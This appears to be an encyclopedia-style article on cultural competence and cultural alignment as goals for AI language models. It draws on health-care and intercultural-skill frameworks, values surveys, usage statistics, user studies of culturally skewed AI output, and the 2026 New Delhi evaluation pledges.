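# Cultural competence and cultural alignment as goals for AI systems

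## Culture, language models and the idea of alignment

Cultural competence and cultural alignment are goals that researchers and companies set for artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose users live in many societies. Cultural competence broadly means communicating effectively and appropriately with people of different cultures. AI researchers took the term from health care, social work and the study of intercultural communication. Cultural alignment means that a system's answers or behaviour agree with the values and norms of a specified group. The term grew out of work on making AI systems behave as people intend.

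An ordinary request shows why people might want such goals. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour et al., 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an AI assistant that they come from Japan and need help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. A grammatical, polite apology could still serve this person badly. Japanese has distinct verb forms and forms of address for speaking to someone senior, so the colleague's age affects almost every sentence. How much to explain, and whether to apologise in person or in writing, depends on what people in that workplace expect. But the assistant would also be wrong to assume that every Japanese office expects formality. Practice varies by region, generation and organisation, as Nejadgholi and colleagues point out, and a stiff apology might seem odd where the user works.

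Many requests do not depend on culture. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the boiling point of water as a question with the same answer everywhere, and tipping a driver in Japan as one that needs cultural knowledge.

### How a language model comes to answer as it does

The assistant in the example is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the first stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. Over trillions of words and word parts, the model picks up grammar, facts and habits of phrasing. It also picks up how common different patterns are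 in the training text, so if most of the workplace apologies there come from American offices, the model is more likely to produce an American apology than another kind. Nejadgholi and colleagues describe the training data of today's models as mainly English and Western-centric.

More text about Japan would help only partly, because outsiders write much of the text about any group. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make this point in *Culture is Not Trivia* about collections of cultural facts that researchers extract from online discussion, arguing that these collections mainly capture the stereotypes of whoever wrote the text. For example, a statement that people in the American Midwest say "pop" for fizzy drinks mainly reflects what the writer believes about Midwesterners. A model that learns from the web may pick up stereotypes in the same way.

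After the first stage a model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. People write sample answers, and other people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Many developers now give part of this judging to AI systems that apply written principles. Culture influences this training too. A rater choosing between a brief, frank apology and a longer, more deferential one will probably pick the one that sounds like an apology where that rater grew up. The people who write the raters' instructions also have their own norms.

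The wider aim behind this second stage is alignment, which means getting an AI system to act in accordance with people's intentions and values. Sometimes people agree on what they want, as when everyone wants a model not to invent train times. In the apology example, however, two raters can disagree without either being wrong, so calling a model "aligned" means little without specifying with whom. Cultural alignment addresses this by specifying the group with which the model is to be aligned.

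### What counts as culture

Describing a group's norms as its culture assumes a definition of culture, but scholars have never agreed on one. Zhou and colleagues note that some anthropologists have abandoned the concept because it tends to reduce people to a fixed essence and mark them as "other". Much of the difficulty is in drawing boundaries between cultures. Researchers often treat a country as a culture, although political history determined its borders and the people within them differ. In *Cultural Humility Versus Cultural Competence*, Tervalon and Murray-García (1998) repeat an example from the counselling literature of a patient who is Mexican American, male, a father, a husband, a Catholic, a mechanic, a night-school student and a resident of East Los Angeles. Only the patient can explain how these identities combine, or which of them matters to the illness at hand. Cultures also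 change as people talk, argue and imitate one another, so lists of cultural facts go out of date.

Culture here means the knowledge, practices, norms and values that members of a group broadly share and that distinguish the group from others. The word "broadly" allows for exceptions, such as the unusual Japanese office, and a group need not be a nation.

To make culture easier to work with, Dev and colleagues at Google Research divide it into what people make, what they do, and what they know and value. The first category covers food, clothing, buildings and art. The second covers rituals, weddings, festivals and sports. The third covers moral values, social norms, history, ways of communicating and beliefs, including stereotypes. The categories overlap (sport is both something people do and something they produce), but the team separated beliefs from behaviour because testing a model's stored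 knowledge differs from testing how it uses that knowledge. A model might correctly answer a quiz question about the importance of seniority in many Japanese workplaces, then draft an overly casual apology to a senior colleague there.

### Cultural competence in health and social care

Professionals who work with people encountered the same gap between knowing and doing decades earlier. *Cultural Competence Interventions in European Healthcare* traces the study of cultural competence to the United States in the mid-20th century, amid civil rights campaigns and concern about discrimination. Medical anthropologists later added an interest in how beliefs about illness differ.

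*Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989) defines cultural competence as a set of consistent behaviours, attitudes and policies that allows a system, agency or group of professionals to work effectively in cross-cultural situations. Later writers cite this definition most often. Cross and colleagues wrote for American agencies serving children with severe emotional disturbances, and they concentrated on African American, Asian American, Hispanic American and Native American families, who had had little say in how those agencies ran. They applied the term to organisations as much as to individuals. In their view, a competent agency values diversity, examines its own culture, pays attention to what happens when cultures meet, builds cultural knowledge into the institution and adapts its services. They also wanted members of minority communities on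 the boards and planning committees.

They placed competence on a scale of six positions. The lowest is cultural destructiveness, which covers policies that destroy a culture and harm the people in it. Next is incapacity, where bias and paternalism leave an agency unable to help, followed by blindness, the belief that colour and culture make no difference and all people are the same. An agency at pre-competence has noticed its weaknesses and started to fix some of them. Competence follows, and then proficiency, where an agency adds to the profession's knowledge through research and new forms of treatment. An assistant that gave everyone the same apology would be at the stage of cultural blindness, whose low rank may surprise readers who think identical treatment is fair.

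Cultural competence in health care was meant to reduce unequal treatment. The 2002 American report *Unequal Treatment* identified racial and ethnic minorities as at particular risk of lower-quality care, and *Cultural Competence in Pediatrics* lists training for health workers among the proposed remedies. Early courses often assumed that clinicians only lacked information about other groups. They also tended to present cultures as static and uniform, a criticism made in *The CARE (Curiosity, Attentiveness, Respect and Responsiveness, and Embodiment) Model*.

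Tervalon and Murray-García, both physicians, had seen how that assumption could lead a clinician to ignore a patient's pain. In one case, a nurse was looking after a Latina patient a few hours after surgery. A Latino doctor heard the patient moaning and remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this, explaining that she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine and "knew" that Hispanic patients over-express pain.

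They also cite research from a university emergency department, where Latino patients with painful long-bone fractures were half as likely as white patients to receive pain relief, whatever their language or insurance. In a follow-up study there, doctors rated pain equally in Latino and white patients with the same injury. This suggests that the gap didn't come from doctors misreading how Latinos express pain, which is the kind of problem a course on other cultures could fix.

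Tervalon and Murray-García did not conclude that facts are useless. A doctor who has never heard of "coining", a Southeast Asian healing practice that leaves lines on the skin, may mistake it for child abuse. They proposed a different goal, cultural humility, which combines a lifelong habit of self-criticism, an effort to correct the imbalance of power between doctor and patient, and partnership with communities. The doctor becomes "the student of the patient" and asks how much culture has to do with the problem, if anything.

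The idea spread widely, though *When in Rome…* reports that several scholars complain it lacks a clear definition. *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required* (Curtis, Jones and colleagues, 2019) goes further than Tervalon and Murray-García. Drawing on a review of 59 articles for a study prompted by Māori health in New Zealand, it argues that unequal care is driven by unequal power, bias and institutional racism, not ignorance of other cultures. Curtis, Jones and colleagues want patients and their communities to judge whether care is culturally safe. The dispute matters when setting goals for AI systems, because a system could pass every test of cultural knowledge while the people it was meant to help remain worse served than others.

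### Three models of intercultural skill

A second tradition developed around students abroad, expatriate managers and the people who train them. Its scholars asked why some people cope well with another culture and others do not. Three of their models recur in writing on AI.

*A Developmental Approach to Training for Intercultural Sensitivity* (Bennett, 1986) describes six stages in how people experience cultural difference. In the first three, which Bennett calls ethnocentric, people see their own culture as the centre of reality. In the last three, the ethnorelative stages, they see it as one culture among several.

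| Stage | How the person experiences cultural difference | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Does not notice it, or only vaguely | Recognising that Asians differ from Westerners, but not that Asian cultures differ from one another |
| Defense | Sees it as a threat and ranks cultures | Treating one's own culture as the peak of human development |
| Minimization | Treats it as superficial | "We are all God's children", of people who follow another god |
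| Acceptance | Respects it and sees one's own culture as relative | "It's not bad or good, it's just different" |
| Adaptation | Can shift perspective and behaviour | An American who, after years in Japan, can take up a largely Japanese outlook |
| Integration | Makes movement between cultures part of their identity | Judging an act by its cultural context and still making an ethical commitment |

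Bennett (2025), in *The Developmental Model of Intercultural Sensitivity for Experiencing Otherness*, says that someone can know a great deal about other cultures and still remain at Minimization on this scale. A person can also imitate another culture's behaviour skilfully while looking down on that culture. He distinguishes sensitivity, the capacity to perceive difference in a complex way, from competent behaviour, which is what a person may do with that capacity.

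The original sequence of stages was based on theory and fifteen years of teaching. Later, observers with little training sorted interview statements into the stages with high consistency. This suggests that the stages are recognisable, but it is weaker evidence that people pass through them in order.

Cultural intelligence, the second model, comes from management research. Earley and Ang (2003) introduced it in *Cultural Intelligence* to explain why some people work well in foreign cultures and others fail. The publisher's summary of their book names three parts, but the version in general use has four, and Ang, Van Dyne and colleagues (2007), in *Cultural Intelligence*, credit all four to the 2003 book. The cognitive part is knowledge of norms, practices and institutions. The metacognitive part is awareness of one's own assumptions and the ability to check and revise them during an encounter.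 The motivational part is the interest and confidence to engage, and the behavioural part is the ability to vary words, tone, gesture and expression.

Ang and colleagues built a 20-item scale for the four parts and ran three studies with 794 people in the United States and Singapore. Cognitive and metacognitive scores predicted how well people judged cross-cultural situations, while motivational and behavioural scores predicted how well they adapted. The team had expected all four parts to predict task performance, but only the metacognitive and behavioural scores did so consistently. People who knew more about cultures were better at analysing an encounter, but they did not reliably perform tasks better.

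Darla Deardorff, a specialist in international education, asked experts what they meant by "competence". In *A model of intercultural competence*, Deardorff (2006) reports that 20 of them proposed and rated definitions over successive rounds until at least 80% agreed on the key characteristics. *Intercultural Competence Model* (Deardorff, 2006) presents the result as a cycle that starts with attitudes of respect, openness and curiosity. These support knowledge, including knowledge of one's own culture, and skills such as listening, observing and interpreting. Together they lead to an internal change, in which the person becomes more flexible and empathetic and can see a situation from another frame of reference. The external outcome is behaviour that is both effective and appropriate. In the apology example, the behaviour is effective if the colleague accepts the apology and appropriate if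 its manner suits the relationship.

An expert consensus shows how a profession uses a term, but it cannot show that people who fit the description get better results. The panel was also cautious about measurement. In Deardorff's earlier dissertation, *The Identification and Assessment of Intercultural Competence as a Student Outcome*, the experts favoured a mix of methods, including interviews, observation, and judgements by both oneself and others.

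All three models describe people, who have motives and attitudes that a language model may not have. When Nejadgholi and colleagues adapt these three models to AI, they therefore keep only the elements that can show in a system's text.

### Surveys of values

Cultural alignment instead requires a record of what a group values, which researchers usually take from one of two large surveys.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, developed the first of his cultural dimensions from questionnaires that employees of IBM filled in around 1970. There are now six: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. One item asks people to imagine an ideal job and rate how important it would be to have "sufficient time for your personal or home life". In the 2013 version of the questionnaire, answers run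 from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). Researchers average each item across a country's respondents and put the averages into a formula. For individualism it is:

Individualism = 35 × (job security − personal time) + 35 × (a job that family and friends respect − interesting work) + a constant

Each phrase stands for the country's average answer on that item, and the constant shifts the scores into a convenient range. Suppose respondents in some country average 1.6 on personal time and 2.0 on job security. They care more about personal time, and the first part of the formula adds 35 × 0.4, or 14 points, to the country's individualism score.

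The World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run in waves since 1981, covers more topics. Interviewers ask national samples about religion, family, work, politics and trust in other people. In *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, Bhatt and Diaz (2024) use both surveys to compare countries' values numerically. They take six numbers for each of 94 countries from Hofstede's data, and 249 numbers, one per question, for each of 64 countries from the World Values Survey. They treat each country's list of numbers as a point in space, where a shorter distance between two points represents more similar values.

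A country score is an average of survey respondents' answers. Two countries can have the same score even if opinion is far more divided in one of them, and no score describes a particular citizen. An assistant cannot work out from Japan's power distance score how a particular user should address a colleague. The surveys remain popular in AI research because researchers can put the same questions to a language model and compare its answers with a country's.

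## The argument that AI systems should work for people of every culture

Researchers can compare a model's answers with a country's survey results, but the comparison gives no reason to want the two to match. The usual reason is an argument about systems that people use all over the world. It has four premises:

1. People in many societies use the same few AI systems.
2. What counts as good help differs between cultures.
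3. Present systems help some cultural groups less well than others.
4. Whoever offers a system to everyone has moral or commercial reasons to close that gap.

The argument's conclusion is that AI systems should work for people of every culture. Usage figures are strong evidence that people around the world use these systems. It is harder to show that some groups get worse help, and people who accept the conclusion often mean different things by "work".

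### Use by country and language

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first three months of 2026. The share was highest in the United Arab Emirates (70.1%), Singapore (63.4%) and Norway (48.6%), and the United States ranked 21st at 31.3%. The world figure reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next update.

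People in richer countries are more likely to use AI. In the second quarter, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used it, compared with 16.2% in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But most users live in the South because its population is much larger. The worldwide rate of 18.8% implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South, which puts roughly two thirds of the world's users there.

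Microsoft calculates these figures from data its own products send back, adjusting for its market share and each country's population and internet access. For some countries with too little data, it uses the regional average instead. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this affects many countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the estimates are weakest in some of the places the argument most concerns.

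More than half of ChatGPT's active adult users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* notes that the count covers individual plans and excludes products for companies and schools. The count also reveals little about the cultures of people who write in English, who may live in Lagos or Mumbai. India alone has more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, according to IANS's *India leads global ChatGPT use for coding, data analysis*.

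Some of these people use Chinese systems. The technology news site The Decoder, citing Microsoft's figures for late 2025, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek held 89% of the market in China, and that use of its model was two to four times higher in Africa than elsewhere. The argument therefore applies as much to a Chinese developer with African users as to an American developer.

Microsoft attributes the lower rate of AI use in the Global South to differences in electricity, internet access and digital skills, though AI systems could also suit people there less well. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates of AI use by those shares suggests that roughly 31% of internet users in the North used AI and 23% in the South, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to about 7. Culture may explain part of the remaining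 gap, but so may price, skills or language.

### What people regard as theirs

The workplace apology showed that good help can depend on culture, and a Google survey adds some evidence on which parts of culture matter to people. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 adults in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. Respondents picked the three social identities most important to their culture from a list of 19. Overall, 48% picked religion or tradition, 39% family and 36% nationality. The countries differed widely on the rest of the list. For example, 70% of respondents in Nigeria picked ethnicity or tribe, compared with 12% in Italy, where 60% picked education.

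The team also asked respondents whether any aspect of their culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. In most of the countries, at least 30% said yes, including 39% in India and 41% in Italy, and many others were unsure. Respondents' examples included sacred practices and texts, art and music, and painful history, such as slavery in the United States. One German respondent wanted no images of people at all, because of fakes. Respondents who want their rituals left out might not see a more accurate depiction as an improvement.

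The samples are uneven. Every Nigerian respondent was under 35, and only 56 respondents were from Cameroon. The survey is better evidence that such wishes are common than of how common they are in each country.

### Evidence from users

A low score on a test of cultural knowledge does not show that anyone got worse help. Someone has to ask users or watch them work to find that out.

*Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (Cohere, 2026) reports a survey by Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere recruited people through social media and research communities and received 81 responses from more than 22 countries. About 83% of respondents had a primary language other than English, and 89.5% of these, or about 60 people, said they switched out of it when using AI. They did so mainly because they expected better and more accurate answers in another language, usually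 English. Of all respondents, 63% said an AI system had violated their cultural norms at least once.

Some of the failures were practical. A speaker of Kajkavian, a Croatian dialect, could not find out whether tram eleven was running, but got correct answers in English about a Toronto line under any of its nicknames. Someone who asked in English about the average cost of a wedding in Egypt got estimates unrelated to actual prices there. A German participant complained about mistakes in formality. When asked which tasks they would give to AI more often if it understood their culture better, people most often named creative writing, translation and messages to others.

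These complaints are useful, but the percentages are a poor guide to the views of users in general. People who feel strongly about the subject are more likely to answer such a survey, half of the respondents worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at least daily. Cohere gives no separate results for Americans, who may also feel that AI sometimes violates their norms. Cohere also uses a broad definition of agreement. It counts 67% as agreeing moderately or strongly that AI will further marginalize their culture or reduce it to stereotypes, but this includes everyone who chose 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 38% gave AI less than 5 out of 10 for understanding their culture, so most of this rather critical group rated it 5 or higher.

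An experiment can separate a system's effect from what people say about it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people for online tasks. Each had lived in only one country. They each wrote four pieces in English of at least 50 words: one each on their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. The suggestions were at most ten words long and appeared in grey as the person typed. The other participants wrote unaided.

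Indian participants with AI suggestions took 35% less time than those without, and Americans took 30% less, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The Indians relied on the model more. It wrote about 53% of the text in their finished pieces, compared with 42% in the Americans' (Cliff's delta 0.27, a small effect on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means no overlap between the groups). They also gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted (delta 0.27). Agarwal and colleagues conclude that AI gave Americans greater benefits, which is true per accepted suggestion but not of total time saved.

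The change in style is the more important result. Software turned each piece into 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of pieces on the same topic for similarity, from -1 to 1. Pieces by an Indian and an American writer had an average similarity of 0.48 when both wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions. The effect size, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the scores), was 0.44. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

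Both groups might have moved towards the model's own style, so the team also compared their writing when only one group had the model's suggestions. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22, but American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by only 0.12. Both effects are modest, and they are less certain than the team's significance tests imply, because the tests treat every pair of essays as independent although each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

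The team found further evidence when it trained a simple program to tell Indian from American authors. The program's accuracy fell from 90.6% on unaided pieces to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the leave emails alone, which have no dishes or festivals to identify the author, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Better grammar does not seem to explain the drop, since a grammar checker found no significant decrease in errors in the Indian pieces.

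One Indian participant writing without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, described a festival of lights with sweets, family gatherings, exchanged gifts and "happiness and warmth". The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. Most people did not accept these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indian participants without suggestions chose to write about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with suggestions, almost the same proportion.

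GPT-4o is an old model now, and the tool gave it the essay topic but no information about the writer. In trial runs, it offered Indian suggestions once the opening words supplied an Indian context, so a current assistant that knew more about its user might do better. Chatbot users can at least explain where they live, but autocomplete tools usually give people no way to supply such information, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

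The two studies support a fairly narrow version of the claim that current AI systems serve some groups worse. People outside the English-speaking West often have to do extra work or accept a result that is less their own. Neither study shows how large the difference is across a whole population, or whether it persists in the newest systems.

### Reasons to close the gap

Dev and colleagues list five risks of leaving this gap open. The functional risk is that a system without local knowledge, languages and norms cannot do its job, as in the Croatian tram example. The socio-economic risk is that poor performance slows the spread of AI in new markets and limits its economic benefits there. The equity risk is that some communities face barriers to a technology that helps others. The safety risk is that a system overlooks a local norm and does harm that someone who knew the culture would have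 prevented. The fifth risk is that AI systems spread one dominant culture's view of the world until it crowds out others.

Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, had already described how such failures come about. (Vinodkumar Prabhakaran is a lead author of both papers.) A "cultural incongruency" is a clash between the culture that a system absorbs during development and the expectations of the people who use it. The paper covers image systems as well as text, and it describes five harms:

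- Cultural barriers are differences in performance, as when a vision system cannot recognise a woomera, an Australian spear thrower.
- Hegemonic classifications are the developers' own categories, applied where people divide the world up differently.
- Safety gaps open when protections built for one place fail in another. Software that screens for abuse may miss insults that only local people recognise, and a pedestrian detector trained on Western streets may fail in a city where people cross the road differently.
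- Violations of cultural values include text that mixes sacred words with profane ones.
- Cultural erasure is the loss of a people's knowledge or identity through omission or simplification, as when an image generator draws a mosque whenever someone asks for a symbol of Islam.

Much of the 2026 list repeats the 2022 one, but the economic risk is new, and it gives companies a reason to act. The functional, economic and equity risks all arise when a system works less well for some people, who lose a useful tool while the company loses customers. But a system can spread a dominant culture without failing in this way. Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study finished sooner with the tool's suggestions, so a company that tracked only speed would have considered the tool a success in India.

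Companies have a strong commercial reason to serve a culture well when its market is large. Use of AI rose by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft links both increases to models that handle Korean and Japanese better. This is a correlation, and new national policies also took effect in Japan over the same period. Cohere adds that neglect can reinforce itself, because people who get poor answers stop using a system and their community then supplies less data for improving it.

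A company guided only by profit would still have little reason to support Kajkavian. For small or poor groups, the case has to rest on fairness or on the public role these systems now play. If people need AI to apply for jobs or deal with officials, a developer that invites everyone to use its system but serves some of them badly puts those people at a disadvantage. Usage figures cannot prove this moral claim, which is stronger where people have no good alternative.

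### Objections

A sceptic might attribute most of this evidence to language. Cohere's respondents switched to English because they expected better answers. In earlier research, non-native speakers found writing suggestions more appealing than native speakers did, which could explain why the Indian participants accepted so many of them. If so, developers need to improve their models' Japanese and Hindi more than they need a cultural goal. They have made progress, and Microsoft reports that GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam.

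Language probably explains much of the gap, but it cannot explain why a model writing in English suggested Christmas to Indians ahead of Diwali, or why a question in English about an Egyptian wedding produced the wrong costs. Dev and colleagues also warn that fluency in a local language can create a false sense of competence. A user who reads an apology in flawless Japanese may not suspect that it is wrong for the office, so better language skills could make cultural mistakes harder to notice.

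Others doubt that a global company should try to serve everyone when local developers might do it better. DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market shows that a domestic system can attract a huge number of users, although the main American services are not officially available there. But relying on local developers does little for a community that has none, and a national developer still has to decide which of its country's cultures to serve.

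Adaptation also costs money. Each group needs its own data, raters and tests, and Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that relabelling data for every background in the world would be difficult. Even Google found only 56 people in Cameroon for a survey that aimed for at least 300 per country. The expense is a better reason to set priorities than to do nothing, since developers already spend heavily on quality for the users they know best. A developer with a limited budget might, for example, fix dangerous errors before clumsy festival greetings.

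The objection that some people prefer the default deserves more attention than it usually gets. Of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without suggestions, 11 named a public figure from outside India. An assistant that steered them towards Indian film stars because of their location would have served them worse. Some people may prefer Western or English output only because the alternatives are poor, as when they write in English to get better answers. But some of the preference is taste, and a system can respect that only by letting people choose. The objection therefore counts against a system that assigns people a culture, but not against one that could write well about either Diwali or Christmas.

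Prabhakaran and colleagues say that a perfectly culturally competent system "is not the goal", because culture changes constantly and nobody can simply encode it. They leave open whether even a "culturally cognizant" system is desirable. A developer can accept that view and still fix known failures, but it is harder to reconcile with any promise that a system fully understands a culture.

### Four meanings of "work for everyone"

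People who agree that AI should work for everyone may be asking for quite different things.

| Meaning | What it asks for | Goal it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Everyone can reach the system, afford it and use it in a language they know | More languages, lower prices, better infrastructure |
| Equal quality | People from different groups succeed equally often at what they set out to do | Cultural awareness and cultural competence |
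| Equal fit with one's values | The system's answers agree as well with one group's values as with another's | Cultural alignment, or a design that accommodates several sets of values |
| Equal say in design | Communities help decide what the system does and how to judge it | Shared control over design, testing and rules |

A developer can deliver access, quality or a fit with users' values without delivering the other two. Translating a chatbot into Kajkavian would improve access, but its answers about local trams might still be wrong. A system could also give an observant Muslim accurate prayer times while its advice on family life reflected values that person rejects. Whether that mismatch is a fault depends on whether the developer promised to fit users' values.

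Fit with values is in one respect the most demanding of the four, because members of a group disagree about values. Two siblings in Lagos may want opposite advice about marriage, and an answer that matches the Nigerian average could suit neither. Equal quality avoids some of this difficulty, since both siblings want correct tram times, but not all of it, because people also disagree about what a good leave email looks like.

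Giving communities a say in design can even lead to a system that does less. Some of Van Liemt and colleagues' respondents wanted sacred rituals kept out of AI. If they could influence the design, they might have such material removed, which would lower the system's score on a test of cultural knowledge. Prabhakaran and colleagues ask how far developers could open the process to communities as "co-creators". Consulting people about a finished product would fall short of co-creation, as would a survey of any size.

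The evidence above is mainly about quality, though Microsoft's figures are about access and the drift towards American style in the writing experiment is partly about fit. None of it measures how much say anyone had.

### What governments and developers have endorsed

In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, accepted a general version of this aim when they adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Recommendation lists diversity and inclusiveness among its values and encourages governments to examine how tools such as automatic translation and voice assistants affect the nuances of human language.

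A more specific endorsement came from the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the fourth in a series of global AI summits and the first in the Global South. At the summit, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a pair of voluntary pledges. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that leading AI companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam signed them.

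One pledge is to publish anonymised information about how people use AI. The other is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The Asia Group, a consultancy, describes it in *The Big Picture* as a promise to improve how companies assess their systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. The firm expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe their safety practices. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the evaluation pledge the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy, but note that it is nonbinding.

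The pledge concerns measurement, so a company could keep it by testing its model in forty languages and publishing forty unequal scores. Users and governments could use those scores to see the gaps and press for improvement, but the pledge doesn't promise equal quality. According to the Indian news outlet Zee Business, one of the summit's main messages was broader and held that developing countries should have a real say in how AI is designed, tested and governed. Neither pledge gives those countries a vote on any of these matters.

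## What AI researchers mean by cultural awareness, competence and alignment

The companies that signed the New Delhi pledge promised to test their systems better across languages and cultures. Anyone building such a test must first decide what to measure, but AI researchers have no settled names for the options. Some papers use "cultural awareness", "cultural competence" and "cultural alignment" interchangeably, while others distinguish between them. A buyer who reads that a model scored well on one of these cannot tell from the name whether it knows a culture's customs, communicates well with its members or gives the answers they would give.

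### Overlapping terms

Nejadgholi and colleagues looked at recent tests and found researchers using these terms interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper. Their review was not systematic, but examples are easy to find.

The abstract of *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, a 98-page overview by Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), begins with the need for models to be "culturally sensitive", then mentions a definition of cultural awareness and the ethics of "cultural alignment". Pawar and colleagues start from definitions of culture in anthropology and psychology, and they cover training data, benchmarks, images and practical uses. This scope is so wide that awareness comes close to meaning anything a model might do well with culture, and no single test could show that a system has it.

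Zhou and colleagues give "cultural alignment" as another name for the whole field of research on culture in language technology. *ExCAM* (2026) presents a metric for cultural awareness that flags cultural errors in a text, such as the claim that no Germans like schnitzel. But the paper's reasons for the metric include models' poor alignment with cultural values as well as their gaps in knowledge. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) introduces a "Cultural Alignment Benchmark" for the Igbo, a people of south-eastern Nigeria. The benchmark separates the quality of a model's Igbo from the accuracy of what it writes about Igbo culture, neither of which is agreement with Igbo values.

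Researchers often use the word "alignment" vaguely, and not only in work on culture. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, filtered 37,260 abstracts from a large archive of language-technology research down to 281 papers on aligning AI with social expectations. When annotators labelled what each paper was trying to make systems do, they most often chose "underspecified". Sixteen of the papers formed a cluster on culture. Some work of this kind compares a model's answers with surveys or uses cultural scenarios, and some treats localization or sensitivity as alignment. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers specify what they are aligning, to what, and for whom.

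The confusion can mislead people who choose AI systems. If a vendor calls a quiz about festivals a test of cultural competence, a school or hospital may assume that the model can hold a tactful conversation, which the quiz doesn't measure.

### Knowledge, framing and adaptation

Bhatt and Diaz define cultural competence as the ability to communicate effectively and appropriately with audiences from other social and cultural backgrounds. They write that in people it has three agreed parts: knowledge, skill, and awareness of one's own position and attitudes. They leave out awareness for language models. Other AI researchers have since used the word to mean knowledge of other people's customs, so readers from health care or teaching may expect "cultural awareness" to involve self-examination, which AI tests of that name do not measure.

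In Bhatt and Diaz's sense, a competent system must have the relevant facts and use them in the tasks people bring to it. They asked six models to explain 345 topics, from inertia to elections, to people of 193 nationalities, and to write children's stories on 35 topics. The models adapted their responses. For example, an explanation of legislatures for an American described the Senate and the House of Representatives, and one for an Indian described the Lok Sabha and the Rajya Sabha.

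Bhatt and Diaz then checked whether models wrote similar text for countries with similar values in surveys. The correlation was weak, and they conclude that tests of stored knowledge and tests of how models use it do not agree. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, because two countries can share many values but have differently named parliaments, and a competent explanation of elections would then differ between them. The models also date from 2023 and 2024. The definition has lasted better than the finding, because it directs testers to ordinary tasks such as explaining and storytelling.

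Nejadgholi and colleagues divide the territory into three levels, which they adapted from the models of human intercultural skill:

- **Cultural awareness** is accurate knowledge of a group's practices, norms, history and ways of speaking. A system has to tell similar customs apart, invent none, and avoid merging distinct groups into one.
- **Cultural sensitivity** is a matter of how the system's first answer presents cultural difference. An answer fails if it dismisses the difference ("people everywhere are basically the same"), ranks one culture above another or treats one as the normal case.
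- **Cultural competence** is the ability to adapt during a conversation. A system has to pick up new cultural information from the user, revise what it wrote and repair earlier mistakes.

In the earlier example, a person from Japan wants to apologise to an older colleague. A culturally aware answer gets the facts right. It explains that people in Japanese offices often write to senior colleagues in honorific language, and it includes a draft that does so. It might also state that Japanese workplaces value formality. Nejadgholi and colleagues accept that statement as accurate, but warn that presenting it as a universal rule can reinforce a stereotype.

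A sensitive answer would contain the same draft but describe formality as common but not universal in Japanese workplaces. It would not present a deferential apology as an exaggerated version of a normal one.

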